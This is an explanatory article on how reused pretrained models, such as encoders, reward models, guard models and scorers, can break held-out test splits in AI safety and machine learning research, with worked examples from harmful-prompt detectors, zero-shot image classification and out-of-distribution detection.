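# Reused Models and Held-Out Test Data in AI Safety Research

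## Held-out data and the models that safety studies borrow

In machine learning, a held-out split is the part of a study's data that researchers keep out of training so that they can test a system on cases that played no part in building it. Much AI safety research depends on such tests and on borrowed models. For example, a team that wants to detect dangerous requests usually downloads a language model that somebody else trained and builds a small new part on top. The reused model is a component of the study. If the component's makers trained it on the study's held-out data, the test no longer measures how well the system works on new cases, even if the team kept its own training and test data strictly apart.

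### Why researchers hold data out

A system tested on its own training data can score perfectly by storing the answers. *Dataset splitting*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, points out that a lookup table could do this. Researchers therefore divide their labelled data, usually into three splits. An algorithm fits the system to the training split by adjusting the system's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Researchers use the validation split, also called the development split, to make choices while they develop the system. They don't use the test split until the design is final.

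The validation split matters because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. The Cambridge notes give the example of a researcher with 1,000 items, 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68% of the test items right and the researcher's own method gets 64%. The researcher keeps changing settings and retesting, and after eight experiments the new method reaches 77%. Yet the two methods may be equally good. If each handles 40% of cases reliably and guesses on the rest, its true accuracy is 70%. Every change of setting reshuffles the guesses, and enough changes tested on the same 100 items will produce a high score by chance. The notes advise using the test data only once, if possible.

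A safety study shows the ordinary routine. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares five classifiers that flag harmful prompts and responses. Each classifier produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before it counts as an alarm. The researchers chose the cutoff with the best F1 on the validation set and then left it alone. (F1 is a single number that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught.)

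Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* gives the example of chest X-rays from one patient appearing in both the training and test sets. Leakage is common. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered surveys from 17 fields in which leakage affected 329 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed to far outperform older statistical methods, and found that every paper making this claim failed to reproduce because of leakage.

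How much data leakage inflates a test score depends on the kind of leak. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons between clean and leaky versions of the same experiment and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Copying a fifth of the test records into the training set raised the score by 1.52 percentage points on average. Using test labels to turn categories into numbers raised it by 2.42 points. Rescaling the data with averages from the whole dataset made almost no difference. Sharma recommends splitting the data first and then fitting every data-dependent step on the training part alone, which works for errors in a team's own pipeline. It doesn't protect against contamination of a model's pretraining data, which Sharma's benchmark leaves out, because the model was trained before the team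 had any data to split.

### Encoders, reward models, guard models and scorers

An encoder is a pretrained model that turns text or images into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A study then trains a smaller model on these vectors. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Researchers typically feed the vectors into a simple classifier such as logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number and adds up the weighted numbers (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a filter for harmful prompts this way in *Reflex-Guard*. They used a public encoder, BGE-small, which turns each prompt into 384 numbers, and tried seven kinds of small classifier on its output. Using a collection of 30,568 prompts, they report that the filter catches 95.9% of the harmful ones.

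A large language model can do the same job. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, passed prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and used the 4,096 numbers in its final layer as the vector. They then trained a classifier less than 0.2% of the size of the language model. It reached an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, and 83% to 84% on two other datasets. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) also trained only a small classifier and did not modify the borrowed model. This approach takes little compute, but it also carries whatever the borrowed model learned in its earlier training into the study unchanged.

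A reward model scores responses by how much people, or a stand-in for people, would prefer them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, in which annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. If the two scores are a and b, the model's estimated probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers use these scores to train chatbots or to pick the best of several answers. In a simple safety experiment that uses the scores to pick answers, a chatbot writes sixteen answers to each of a few hundred dangerous requests, the reward model picks one answer per request, and the team counts how many picks are safe. Researchers also test reward models on benchmarks such as RewardBench.

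Guard models are classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Companies run them alongside chatbots as filters, and researchers use them to sort data. To collect examples of harmful answers for *The Safety Reminder* (2025), researchers gave a weakly protected model jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. They then used a guard model, Llama Guard 3, to confirm which answers were harmful, which left 227 examples. Other studies test the guard models themselves. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* tests five classifiers, including Llama Guard 3.

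A scorer is a model that grades the outputs of an experiment and is not itself under test. Any of these models can fill that role. RealToxicityPrompts, a large set of prompts that tend to make language models produce toxic text, relies on the Perspective API, an online service that rates the toxicity of text. *TriEval* (2026) objects that the service can change from one version to the next, which makes results hard to reproduce, and uses a language model as the judge instead. This solves the versioning problem, but the judge is also a borrowed scorer, so the same question about training data applies to it.

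### A detector study with no error in its code

This study is invented, but each step is ordinary. A team wants a detector for harmful prompts that takes little compute. It downloads a public set of 10,000 distinct prompts, half labelled harmful and half harmless, shuffles them, and assigns 8,000 to training, 1,000 to validation and 1,000 to the test. It then downloads a public encoder and uses it unchanged to compute a vector for every prompt. The team fits a logistic regression to the 8,000 training vectors, uses the validation split to set the threshold for flagging a prompt, and evaluates the detector on the test split once. The detector classifies 97% of the test prompts correctly, and the team reports that it recognizes harmful prompts outside its training data.

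Some months later, a member of the team reads the encoder's training record. It lists dozens of public labelled datasets, including the prompt set, with all 10,000 prompts and their labels.

Makers commonly train an encoder by giving it a text with one item that matches it and one that does not, then adjusting the encoder so that the text's vector moves toward the match and away from the other item. If the match for a harmful prompt is the word "harmful", training gathers the harmful prompts in one region and the harmless ones in another, including the 1,000 prompts that the team later held out. The logistic regression then only has to separate two groups that the encoder's training had already moved apart, partly by using the test labels.

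The 97% accurately measures how well the detector sorts prompts that the encoder's makers had already trained the encoder to sort, but the team needs to know how well it sorts fresh ones. It might get 96% of those right, or 80%, and the team can't tell which from this experiment. The inflation is the difference between the reported score and the score the detector would have received without the encoder's earlier exposure to the test prompts.

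A colleague who audits the program will find nothing wrong. The split comes before any fitting, no prompt appears in two splits, and the regression receives only training vectors. Computing vectors for the test prompts is also legitimate, since the detector would have to do that for any new prompt in real use. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have caught the errors in the civil war research by reading the papers, and finding them took a reproducibility study. Here, such a study would confirm the result, because a second run gives 97% again. The fault lies in the encoder's weights, which carry no visible trace of the texts used to train them, so it can be found only by checking the training record.

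*NV-Embed* (2024) describes a text encoder that topped a leading benchmark for such models that year, and lists ToxicConversations among its training data. For datasets with two classes, the encoder's training used the text of the labels as the matching and non-matching items. It used only the training splits of these datasets. The *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) describes the same precaution for another encoder.

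That precaution protects a team only if it uses the dataset's official test split. If the team makes its own split of a public training file that the encoder was trained on, some of the encoder's training text ends up in the new test split. Making new splits is normal practice. Khatri and colleagues, for example, divided roughly 100,000 WildJailbreak prompts 80/10/10 themselves. Their paper gives no reason to think that Llama-3.1-8B was trained on those prompts, but it also reports no check.

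Outside safety research, comparing training records has already exposed accidental overlap between training and test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traces the data behind several pretrained forecasting models. One benchmark had unintentionally tested such models on three datasets from their own pretraining. The best of these models beat its rivals by at most 14% on data new to them, but by far more on the three shared datasets.

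### How this differs from a contaminated benchmark

Most discussion concerns a simpler case, in which the language model being tested was itself trained on the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a recent example. The researchers gave four public base models, which are language models before any tuning for conversation, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them continue past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set, along with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place among the four to last.

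In that case, the study is measuring the ability of the exposed model itself, so a suspicious reader knows to check that model. The detector study is testing a logistic regression with clean training data, so a reader may not think to check the encoder. The continuation probe also doesn't work on an encoder or a typical reward model, because an encoder returns a vector and a typical reward model returns a single number, and neither can write out a test question.

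Ordinary care with one's own data doesn't help much either. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) removes any training prompt that might also appear in its evaluation sets. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) keeps its evaluation prompts apart from its reference examples and openly lists the 100 harmful behaviors of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as development data. These are good practices, but they cover only the data that the team controls. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) makes the same distinction for software engineering, noting that a team can easily compare its own fine-tuning data with its test set, but that overlap with a model's pretraining data is hard to establish.

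The two cases overlap when the component is a base model that a study trains further. Lambert describes early experiments that applied reinforcement learning to the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. Benchmark scores sometimes rose even when the rewards were random, which should happen only if the model's earlier training included data very close to the benchmark. The experimenters meant to measure a training method, but the base model's earlier training confounded the measurement.

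Published code is not enough to establish how often this happens in safety research, so any count depends on training records. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that evaluators do not know what the training data contained for models trained on huge crawls of the web. Sharma's experiments suggest that no single correction for exposure to test data will work for every model, since the same copied test records raised the score of random forests, a flexible kind of classifier, by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by only 0.65. Searching a component's training text for runs of words from the test set can detect exposure. Lambert reports that a search for eight-word runs found safety evaluation prompts in WildChat, a popular open collection of chatbot conversations. But this method requires access to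 the training text, which many makers of components do not release.

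## What it means for a component to break a split

Comparing a component's training record with a test set is useful only if the team knows what kind of match to look for. Identical prompts are the obvious kind, but a component can spoil a test without having been trained on any test items, and training on many of them can leave the score almost unchanged.

### Item, class and source overlap

Item overlap occurs when a test item, or a near copy of it, appears in the component's training data. The invented detector study has complete item overlap because the encoder's training data included all 1,000 test prompts. Near copies count because a prompt with one name changed reveals almost as much about the test item as an exact copy would.

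Class overlap occurs when researchers treat a category as new at test time, but the makers of a reused component had already trained it on that category. Suppose a team builds a detector on a pretrained encoder, trains the detector on prompts about weapons and fraud, then tests it on prompts about self-harm to see whether it recognizes an unfamiliar kind of harm. If the encoder's makers trained it on labelled self-harm prompts, the category isn't new to the system, even if every test prompt is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that using a pretrained model brings its whole training set into a study. Its example is zero-shot learning, where researchers test image classifiers on classes left out of their training, although the pretrained encoder may already have learned some of them.

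Source overlap occurs when the test data and the component's training data come from the same dataset, site or author but share no items. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReuScope*, found the same pattern inside a public dataset of images from swallowable cameras. About 72% of its validation images come from 41 video recordings that also supplied training images. The closest training frame to a validation frame was typically the one right before or after it. No image file from these recordings appears in both the training and validation data, so a search for identical files does not detect the overlap.

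### Inputs alone and inputs with labels

A component may have been exposed to only the test inputs, such as the text of the prompts, or to both the inputs and their labels. Exposure to labels is usually worse, because they can also teach an encoder which prompts to group together. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared over 20 language models on clean benchmark items, items with only the question exposed, and items with both question and answer exposed. Most models scored highest on the items with exposed answers, though exposure in general did not raise scores uniformly.

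Exposure without labels can still matter when a claim depends on what a model could not have learned from its training text. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong pretrained models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The paper warns that the strong models' pretraining text may have included examples of the relevant abilities, whereas a future superhuman model's text might include no examples of superhuman abilities. This "pretraining leakage" could make the results too optimistic. As a partial check, the paper also tested a strong image model pretrained without classification labels. It still did much better than its weak supervisor, AlexNet, an older image classifier.

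### The claim and the component's role

Whether an overlap breaks a split depends on what the researchers want to conclude from the test. The table lists three claims about a detector and the overlaps that undermine each one. The last column describes an unexposed twin, a hypothetical component identical to the real one except that it was not trained on the material in question.

| Claim | Overlap that breaks it | What the twin's training must leave out |
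|---|---|---|
| Works on new prompts from the same collection | Item | The test prompts and near copies |
| Works on new kinds of harm | Item or class | Every example of the held-out kinds of harm |
| Works on prompts from other sources | Item or source | Everything from the test prompts' source |

An encoder whose training included other prompts from the test collection can therefore support the first claim but not the third. If researchers report only that their detector "generalizes", readers cannot tell which overlaps matter.

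The effect of exposure to test data also depends on the component's role in the experiment. An encoder's exposure affects the features, as in the detector study. A reward model can supply a training signal, and then what it learned about the test prompts reaches the chatbot only through the chatbot's training. The effect is more direct if the reward model chooses among answers to the test prompts, as in the experiment with sixteen answers per dangerous request. If its developers trained it on those requests with the safe answers marked as preferred, it may choose well on them and worse on requests that were not in its training data. The simplest case is a guard model that is itself being tested, because any benefit from exposure directly raises its score.

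A scorer is different because it measures the result. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for economists. When a language model predicts outcomes, they require no overlap between its training data and the evaluation data. When it labels text for a later analysis, they require a small hand-labelled sample to estimate and correct for the model's errors. The second requirement suits a scorer such as the HarmBench classifier, which labels whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. Exposure to the test requests might even make its labels more accurate. The team needs to know how often the scorer errs on the answers in this experiment, and whether it errs more often for one method than another.

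### Where the fault fits among known kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. In the first group, researchers fail to separate training from test data. They may have no test set, preprocess data or select features using both sets, or leave duplicates across the split. The second group has a single type, in which the model uses features it should not have. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In the third group, the test set does not represent the cases the claim is about. It may contain data from before the training period, depend on the training data (for instance through shared patients), or come from a biased sample.

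Kapoor and Narayanan do not mention borrowed models in any of their eight types of leakage. An encoder with item overlap is closest to the type in which researchers process training and test data together. It resembles filling in missing values with averages from the whole dataset, except that somebody else did the fitting before the study began. Class overlap belongs in the third group because the test categories are not new in the way the claim requires. Source overlap is a form of dependence between training and test data, which Kapoor and Narayanan allow when the claim is about data with the same dependence. It is therefore acceptable for a detector's test data to share a source with its encoder's training data if the detector is built for that one forum, but not if it is meant for any website.

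Kapoor and Narayanan originally counted 329 affected papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), lowered the count to 294, and by May 2024 their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. They describe the original count as a lower bound because they collected existing reviews, most of which examined papers without checking their code or data. The count therefore gives little indication of how common exposed encoders are.

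### How much exposure changes a score

Let p be the overlap rate, meaning the share of test items that also appear in the component's training data. Then:

inflation = p × (accuracy on exposed items − accuracy an unexposed twin would have on the same items)

The other test items drop out of the formula because it assumes that the twin would do equally well on them. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this assumption in language models. It trained pairs of models on the same text, but inserted benchmark questions into the training data of one model in each pair. Inserting a question just once raised accuracy on that question, but accuracy on the benchmark's other questions rose little or not at all. The assumption is riskier for an encoder trained on thousands of labelled prompts from one collection, because the encoder may also improve on the rest of that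 collection. Whether that improvement counts as inflation again depends on the claim.

Suppose a test has 500 items and the encoder's training data includes 60 of them, so p is 12%. The detector gets 95% of those 60 right and 80% of the other 440. That makes 57 + 352 = 409 correct answers, or 81.8%. An obvious correction is to drop the 60 exposed items and report the 80% on the clean subset, which suggests that exposure added 1.8 points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the estimated performance gain.

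But the 60 items may have been easier to begin with. People probably copy short, blatant prompts more often than subtle ones, and blatant prompts are easier to classify. If an unexposed twin would get 88% of the 60 right, the true inflation is 0.12 × (95 − 88) = 0.84 points. The other 0.96 points of the gap come from the difference in difficulty, 0.12 × (88 − 80). If the 60 items were instead hard, and the twin would get only 60% of them right, the inflation is 4.2 points and the correct score is 77.6%, so even the clean subset's 80% is too high.

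Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how much this matters. They compared a Hubble model with 8 billion parameters to its real unexposed twin. They repeatedly drew 500-question tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on academic subjects, with 30% of the questions exposed. In the cases below, the exposed model's training data contained 64 or 256 copies of each exposed question. One correction gave less weight to questions that the model appeared to have memorized, which is a softer version of dropping them. The table gives the typical error against the twin's score, in percentage points.

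| Exposed questions | Error with no correction | Error after down-weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 29.2 | 22.3 |

When the exposed questions were easy, the correction made the estimate worse, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When they were hard, the correction removed only a small part of the error. The number of copies also mattered. With random exposure and one copy per question, the uncorrected error was only 1.8 points.

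The same ambiguity affects results from ordinary models, for which no twin exists. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, divides MMLU into questions that appear in the training data of OLMo-2, another open model, and questions that don't. OLMo-2 and one of the Gaperon models each scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, and Mistral-7B scored 5.4 points higher. The matched questions may be easier, or the other models' training data may contain them too, and in either case OLMo-2's gap doesn't measure how much seeing the questions in training inflated its score.

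Reassuring results need the same care. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, overlaps with the models' training data, with virtually no effect on the score. The models may have seen these questions without scoring higher as a result. But the estimate compares the score on the full benchmark with the score on the part that doesn't overlap, so it could miss some inflation if the overlapping questions were harder.

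If p is 100%, the clean subset is empty and this comparison is impossible. This happens in the invented detector study, and also in a test on new kinds of harm if the encoder's makers trained it on all of those kinds. Singh and colleagues' method fails even before p reaches 100%, because a very small clean subset gives too noisy a score.

Retraining a model without the shared material can remove useful training examples along with the overlap, so the retrained model may not be a fair comparison. When Choi and colleagues removed the 41 recordings and five similar images from the training data, average accuracy across the image classes fell from 82.5% to 61.2% on the public validation set but rose by 1.38 points on validation images from other sources. They conclude that the drop shows how sensitive the result is to removing that source, and that it does not measure how much the overlap inflated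 accuracy. A fair comparison would need to replace the removed material with comparable training images from another source.

### When a shared component cancels out of a comparison

Researchers often care more about whether method A beats method B than about a detector's exact score. If both methods use the same exposed encoder, the inflation in their scores cancels only if both gain equally on the exposed items. The measured difference between them is the true difference plus p × (A's gain on exposed items − B's gain on exposed items), where p is the share of test items that are exposed. If A gains 7 points on the exposed items and B gains 1, the measured difference shifts in A's favor by 0.72 points when p is 12% and by 6 points when p is 100%.

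A and B could plausibly gain equally if they are small classifiers of the same type, trained on the same vectors with slightly different settings, but equal gains are unlikely if one method relies more on the component than the other does. A keyword filter that doesn't use the encoder gains nothing from the encoder's exposure to the test data, so comparing the filter with a method that does use the encoder inflates the difference by that method's full gain. A method that would get 98% right without exposure can gain at most 2 points, while a less accurate method could gain more.

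In image research, changing the shared encoder can reverse a ranking. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared training only a final layer on top of a pretrained encoder with adjusting the whole network. They tested whether a system trained on some styles of picture, such as clip art and product photos, works on a style left out of training. On pictures of household and office objects, with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, training only the final layer won by 67.9% to 65.5%. With an encoder of the same design that had learned from images without labels, adjusting the whole network won by 57.3% to 43.4%.

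The two encoders differ in quality as well as in exposure to labels, so we can't attribute the reversal to inflation alone. But a second result supports Yu and colleagues' explanation. On another dataset, the two methods were about equal on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but training only the final layer did 31 points worse than the other method on sketches. When Yu and colleagues retested ten published methods with label-free encoders, the ranking changed.

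A comparison of one model before and after training can fail in the same way, even though both versions have the same exposure to the test data. Experiments that trained Qwen models with random rewards are an example. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none word for word on a benchmark released after the model. Training with random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score but helped a Llama model little or not at all. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance.

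Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorized. Part of the apparent gain also came from the prompt format. The base model did much worse with the official chat template, so its starting score was too low. Qwen's exposure to the test data stayed constant, but training changed how much that exposure affected the score.

### How test items get into components

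Makers put some test items in a component's training data on purpose, by including public labelled datasets. Others come in through synthetic data. For example, prompts from Magpie, a method for getting language models to write training prompts, turned out to overlap with a reward model benchmark. A component also inherits any test items in its base model's training data. A guard model's makers may publish every example they used and still know little about what its base model was trained on.

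Test questions can also reach training data through web pages. Godey and colleagues found a quiz website with a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, complete with answers and explanations. The site is in DCLM, a filtered collection of web text that OLMo-2's makers used. They also searched for exact matches and found 24% of all MMLU questions in OLMo-2's training data, against 1% for the earlier OLMo-1. Some matches mean little because the question is generic, such as "Which of the following statements is true?". Web pages can also cause source overlap. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, takes many of its passages from the how-to site WikiHow, and a web crawl can easily include the original pages.

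Filtering can then make exposure more likely. Developers use classifiers to score web pages for quality and keep only the best. Godey and colleagues added 35 benchmark questions with their solutions to a collection of 99,965 web documents and scored everything with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If developers keep only that top 5%, a leaked question in it makes up about 20 times as large a share of the training data as it did before filtering.

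The likely reason is that DCLM's makers trained the classifier to prefer synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, both of which tend to pair a short question with a direct answer. Godey and colleagues' classifier, trained on broader judgments of accuracy, clarity and usefulness, did not noticeably favor the benchmark questions. The experiment used only 35 documents, all neatly formatted, so leaked items on messier pages might rank lower. A filter also can't add test items that the crawl didn't contain.

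Developers can remove known test items before training, but they have a competitive reason not to. Godey and colleagues chose not to decontaminate their training data because they expected to compare their models with others whose makers had not decontaminated theirs thoroughly or had not disclosed their data.

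## Encoders that were trained on the held-out classes

The best-documented case of class overlap comes from zero-shot learning, in which image classifiers rely on descriptions of the held-out classes instead of labelled examples. Animals with Attributes (AWA1), a standard dataset for the task, describes each of 50 animals using 85 attributes, such as stripes and hooves. Researchers train a system on labelled pictures of 40 animals and test it on pictures of the other ten.

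Many of these systems use a borrowed encoder to turn each picture into a vector x, and represent the attributes of each class as a second vector y. The system learns a table of weights W and calculates a match score, xᵀWy, which is high when the picture's features match the class's attributes. For a test picture, it calculates the score for each of the ten new animals and picks the animal with the highest score. Weights fitted to tigers can link striped fur to the attribute "stripes", which helps the system recognize a zebra without any labelled zebras. The researchers train only W, so keeping the ten test animals out of their own training pictures does not ensure that the encoder was never trained on those animals.

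### Test animals that were already in ImageNet

Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, found that their encoder had already been trained on some of the test classes. They used ResNet-101, a common encoder that had been trained to sort pictures into the 1,000 labelled classes of ImageNet-1K. Those classes included six of AWA1's ten test animals, among them the chimpanzee, the leopard and the hippopotamus, and seven of the 12 test classes in aPY, a small dataset of animals and everyday objects. The overlap was much smaller in SUN, a dataset of scenes (six of 72), and in CUB, a dataset of bird species (one of 50).

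Xian and colleagues argue that extracting features is part of training, so a class used to train the encoder is not unseen. They noticed that every method they tested was more accurate on the test classes that overlap with ImageNet-1K than on the rest, but they give no figures for the gap. They then made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of which are in ImageNet-1K.

An extended version by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), also titled *Zero-Shot Learning*, compares 13 methods on the old and new splits, always with the same encoder. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the two datasets with the most overlap. The methods, abbreviated in the table, differ mainly in how they connect pictures to descriptions.

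| Method | AWA1, old split | AWA1, new split | aPY, old split | aPY, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6 | 53.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| GFZSL | 80.5 | 68.3 | 51.3 | 38.4 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 30.9 | 39.7 |
| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| LATEM | 74.8 | 55.1 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| ESZSL | 74.7 | 58.2 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| DEVISE | 72.9 | 54.2 | 35.4 | 39.8 |
| SYNC | 72.2 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 23.9 |
| SSE | 68.8 | 60.1 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
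| CONSE | 63.6 | 45.6 | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| CMT | 58.9 | 39.5 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| DAP | 57.1 | 44.1 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| IAP | 48.1 | 35.9 | 22.4 | 36.6 |

On AWA1, every method does worse on the new split, but the size of the drop varies widely. SAE loses 27.6 points and falls from first to ninth, while SJE loses only 11.1 and rises from fourth to second. (Xian and colleagues name SJE as the best method on the new split, but GFZSL scores higher in their table.) In their ranking across datasets, SYNC dropped from second to seventh. A researcher who relied on the old results could easily have chosen the wrong method.

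### How much of the drop comes from exposure

The new splits removed the exposed classes, but they also changed the test. The new AWA1 test uses different animals, which may be harder to recognize from their attributes. The systems also had fewer training pictures. Xian and colleagues set aside some pictures of the training classes for another experiment, which reduced the AWA1 training set from 24,295 to 19,832. The aPY training set shrank from 12,695 to 5,932, mostly because the new test classes contain many more of the dataset's pictures than the old ones.

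If exposure explained most of the change, accuracy should have fallen almost as much on aPY as on AWA1, since the share of exposed test classes was nearly the same. The table below compares the average change in accuracy over the 13 methods.

| Dataset | Exposed test classes in the old split | Average change on the new split, in points | Methods that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | 6 of 10 | −16.5 | 13 |
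| aPY | 7 of 12 | +0.6 | 3 |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | −1.9 | 11 |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | −0.8 | 9 |

Nine methods score higher on aPY's new split, and one stays the same. Exposure may still have had an effect there, because the new test has 7,924 pictures instead of 2,644 and covers different classes, and easier classes could have hidden a real loss. But the result shows that changing the classes can affect scores as much as removing the exposure, so the AWA1 drop can't be taken as a measure of inflation.

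A rough calculation for SAE supports the same conclusion. Suppose SAE would have classified the four unexposed animals in the old test with 53.0% accuracy, as it did the ten in the new one. It would then have needed 99% accuracy on the six exposed animals to reach its old average of 80.6%, because 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 53 = 80.6. That is suspiciously close to perfect, so harder animals or the smaller training set probably account for part of SAE's drop in accuracy. The same calculation for SJE gives a more believable 84%.

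Xian and colleagues repeated the comparison on AWA2, a new collection of pictures of the same 50 animals, and the average drop was again about 16 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on AWA1's particular pictures, though it could still depend on the choice of animals.

A better test would keep the classes fixed and change only the encoder. The closest example in the paper is SYNC, whose developers had reported 62.8% on SUN. They told Xian and colleagues that their encoder was trained on MIT Places, a large scene dataset that shares classes with both the training and test sets of SUN. With the ImageNet encoder, SYNC scored 59.1% on the same split.

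The 3.7-point difference is itself confounded. An encoder trained on scenes should be better at recognizing scenes even if its makers had left out every SUN test class, and the two networks may also differ in design. The ImageNet encoder isn't completely clean either, because of the six shared classes. Ordinary differences in procedure can also have larger effects. For example, ESZSL's published SUN result came from a test with only ten classes, and Xian and colleagues report 64.3% for that test, compared with 57.3% for all 72.

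The evidence that the old splits were faulty is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much the fault affected scores. Chimpanzees are not a new class for an encoder trained on labelled chimpanzees, regardless of how many points SAE gained.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

In these tests, the system chooses only among the new classes, so it never has to determine whether a picture shows something new. When Xian and colleagues also let the systems choose from the training classes, ALE's accuracy on AWA1's new test animals fell from 59.9% to 16.8%, and no other method did better. A system in real use faces this harder problem because unfamiliar inputs aren't marked as such in advance.

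An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that don't belong to any class a classifier was trained to recognize, so that the system can ask a person for help or decline to answer. Detecting these inputs is a standard safety task because classifiers often assign them to a known class with high confidence. Many detectors use vectors from a pretrained network, which may have been trained on the held-out classes, as can also happen with zero-shot systems.

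Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built a test set called NINCO for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. They were mainly concerned with a different fault, in which supposedly unfamiliar test images contain objects from the classifier's own classes. A good detector loses points on such images for correctly recognizing those objects. In a sample of 400 images from one popular test set, 59.5% of the images they could judge had this fault. NINCO contains 5,879 images from 64 classes, and they checked every image by eye.

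They also looked for class overlap in the pretraining data. Many of the best detectors use networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with 21,843 classes, and 55 of NINCO's 64 classes overlap with it. Hendrycks and colleagues had raised the concern in 2022 that pretraining on ImageNet-21k might have helped on an older test partly because it included many of the "unseen" classes.

If exposure explains the advantage of these networks, pretraining should help more on the 55 overlapping classes than on the other nine. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepted. They tested seven network designs with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows the average reduction in that share from pretraining, in percentage points, calculated from their results for three detection methods.

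| Detection method | Reduction on the 9 classes outside ImageNet-21k | Reduction on the 55 classes inside |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 13.9 | 13.3 |

The simplest method flags an image when the classifier gives no class a high probability. With this method, pretraining helps about twice as much on the overlapping classes as on the others. The Mahalanobis method flags images whose vectors lie far from those of the known classes, and with it pretraining helps more on the classes that don't overlap. A variant that also compares each vector with the training data as a whole shows almost no difference between the two groups.

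Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that overlap makes no substantial difference, but they warn that the groups differ in size and difficulty. A few unusual classes can easily shift an average over nine. Even networks without ImageNet-21k pretraining get different results on the two groups. For example, using the highest class probability, one such network, ConvNeXt-B, wrongly accepted 74.1% of images from the nine classes and 63.2% from the 55. The results show that pretraining can help with classes outside ImageNet-21k, so the benefit can't come only from direct exposure, but they are too noisy to rule out an extra benefit of several points on exposed classes.

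Pretraining on a held-out class also doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as unfamiliar. A classifier for the ImageNet-21k classes labelled 92% of NINCO's pictures of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. The best detector, built on a network pretrained on the same collection, accepted 98% of these pictures as familiar, often because it confused the animals with sea lions.

### What "unseen" should mean

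Researchers use "unseen" in two ways. Xian and colleagues call a test class unseen only if no part of the system, including the encoder, was trained on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as unseen if it contains none of the task's 1,000 classes, even if the network's pretraining included pictures of the same kind of object.

The looser definition has practical advantages. People who deploy a detector will use a pretrained encoder, so they want to know how well the whole system works, including anything useful the encoder has already learned. Retraining a large encoder for every new test would also be expensive, and the retrained encoder might be worse than the one people use.

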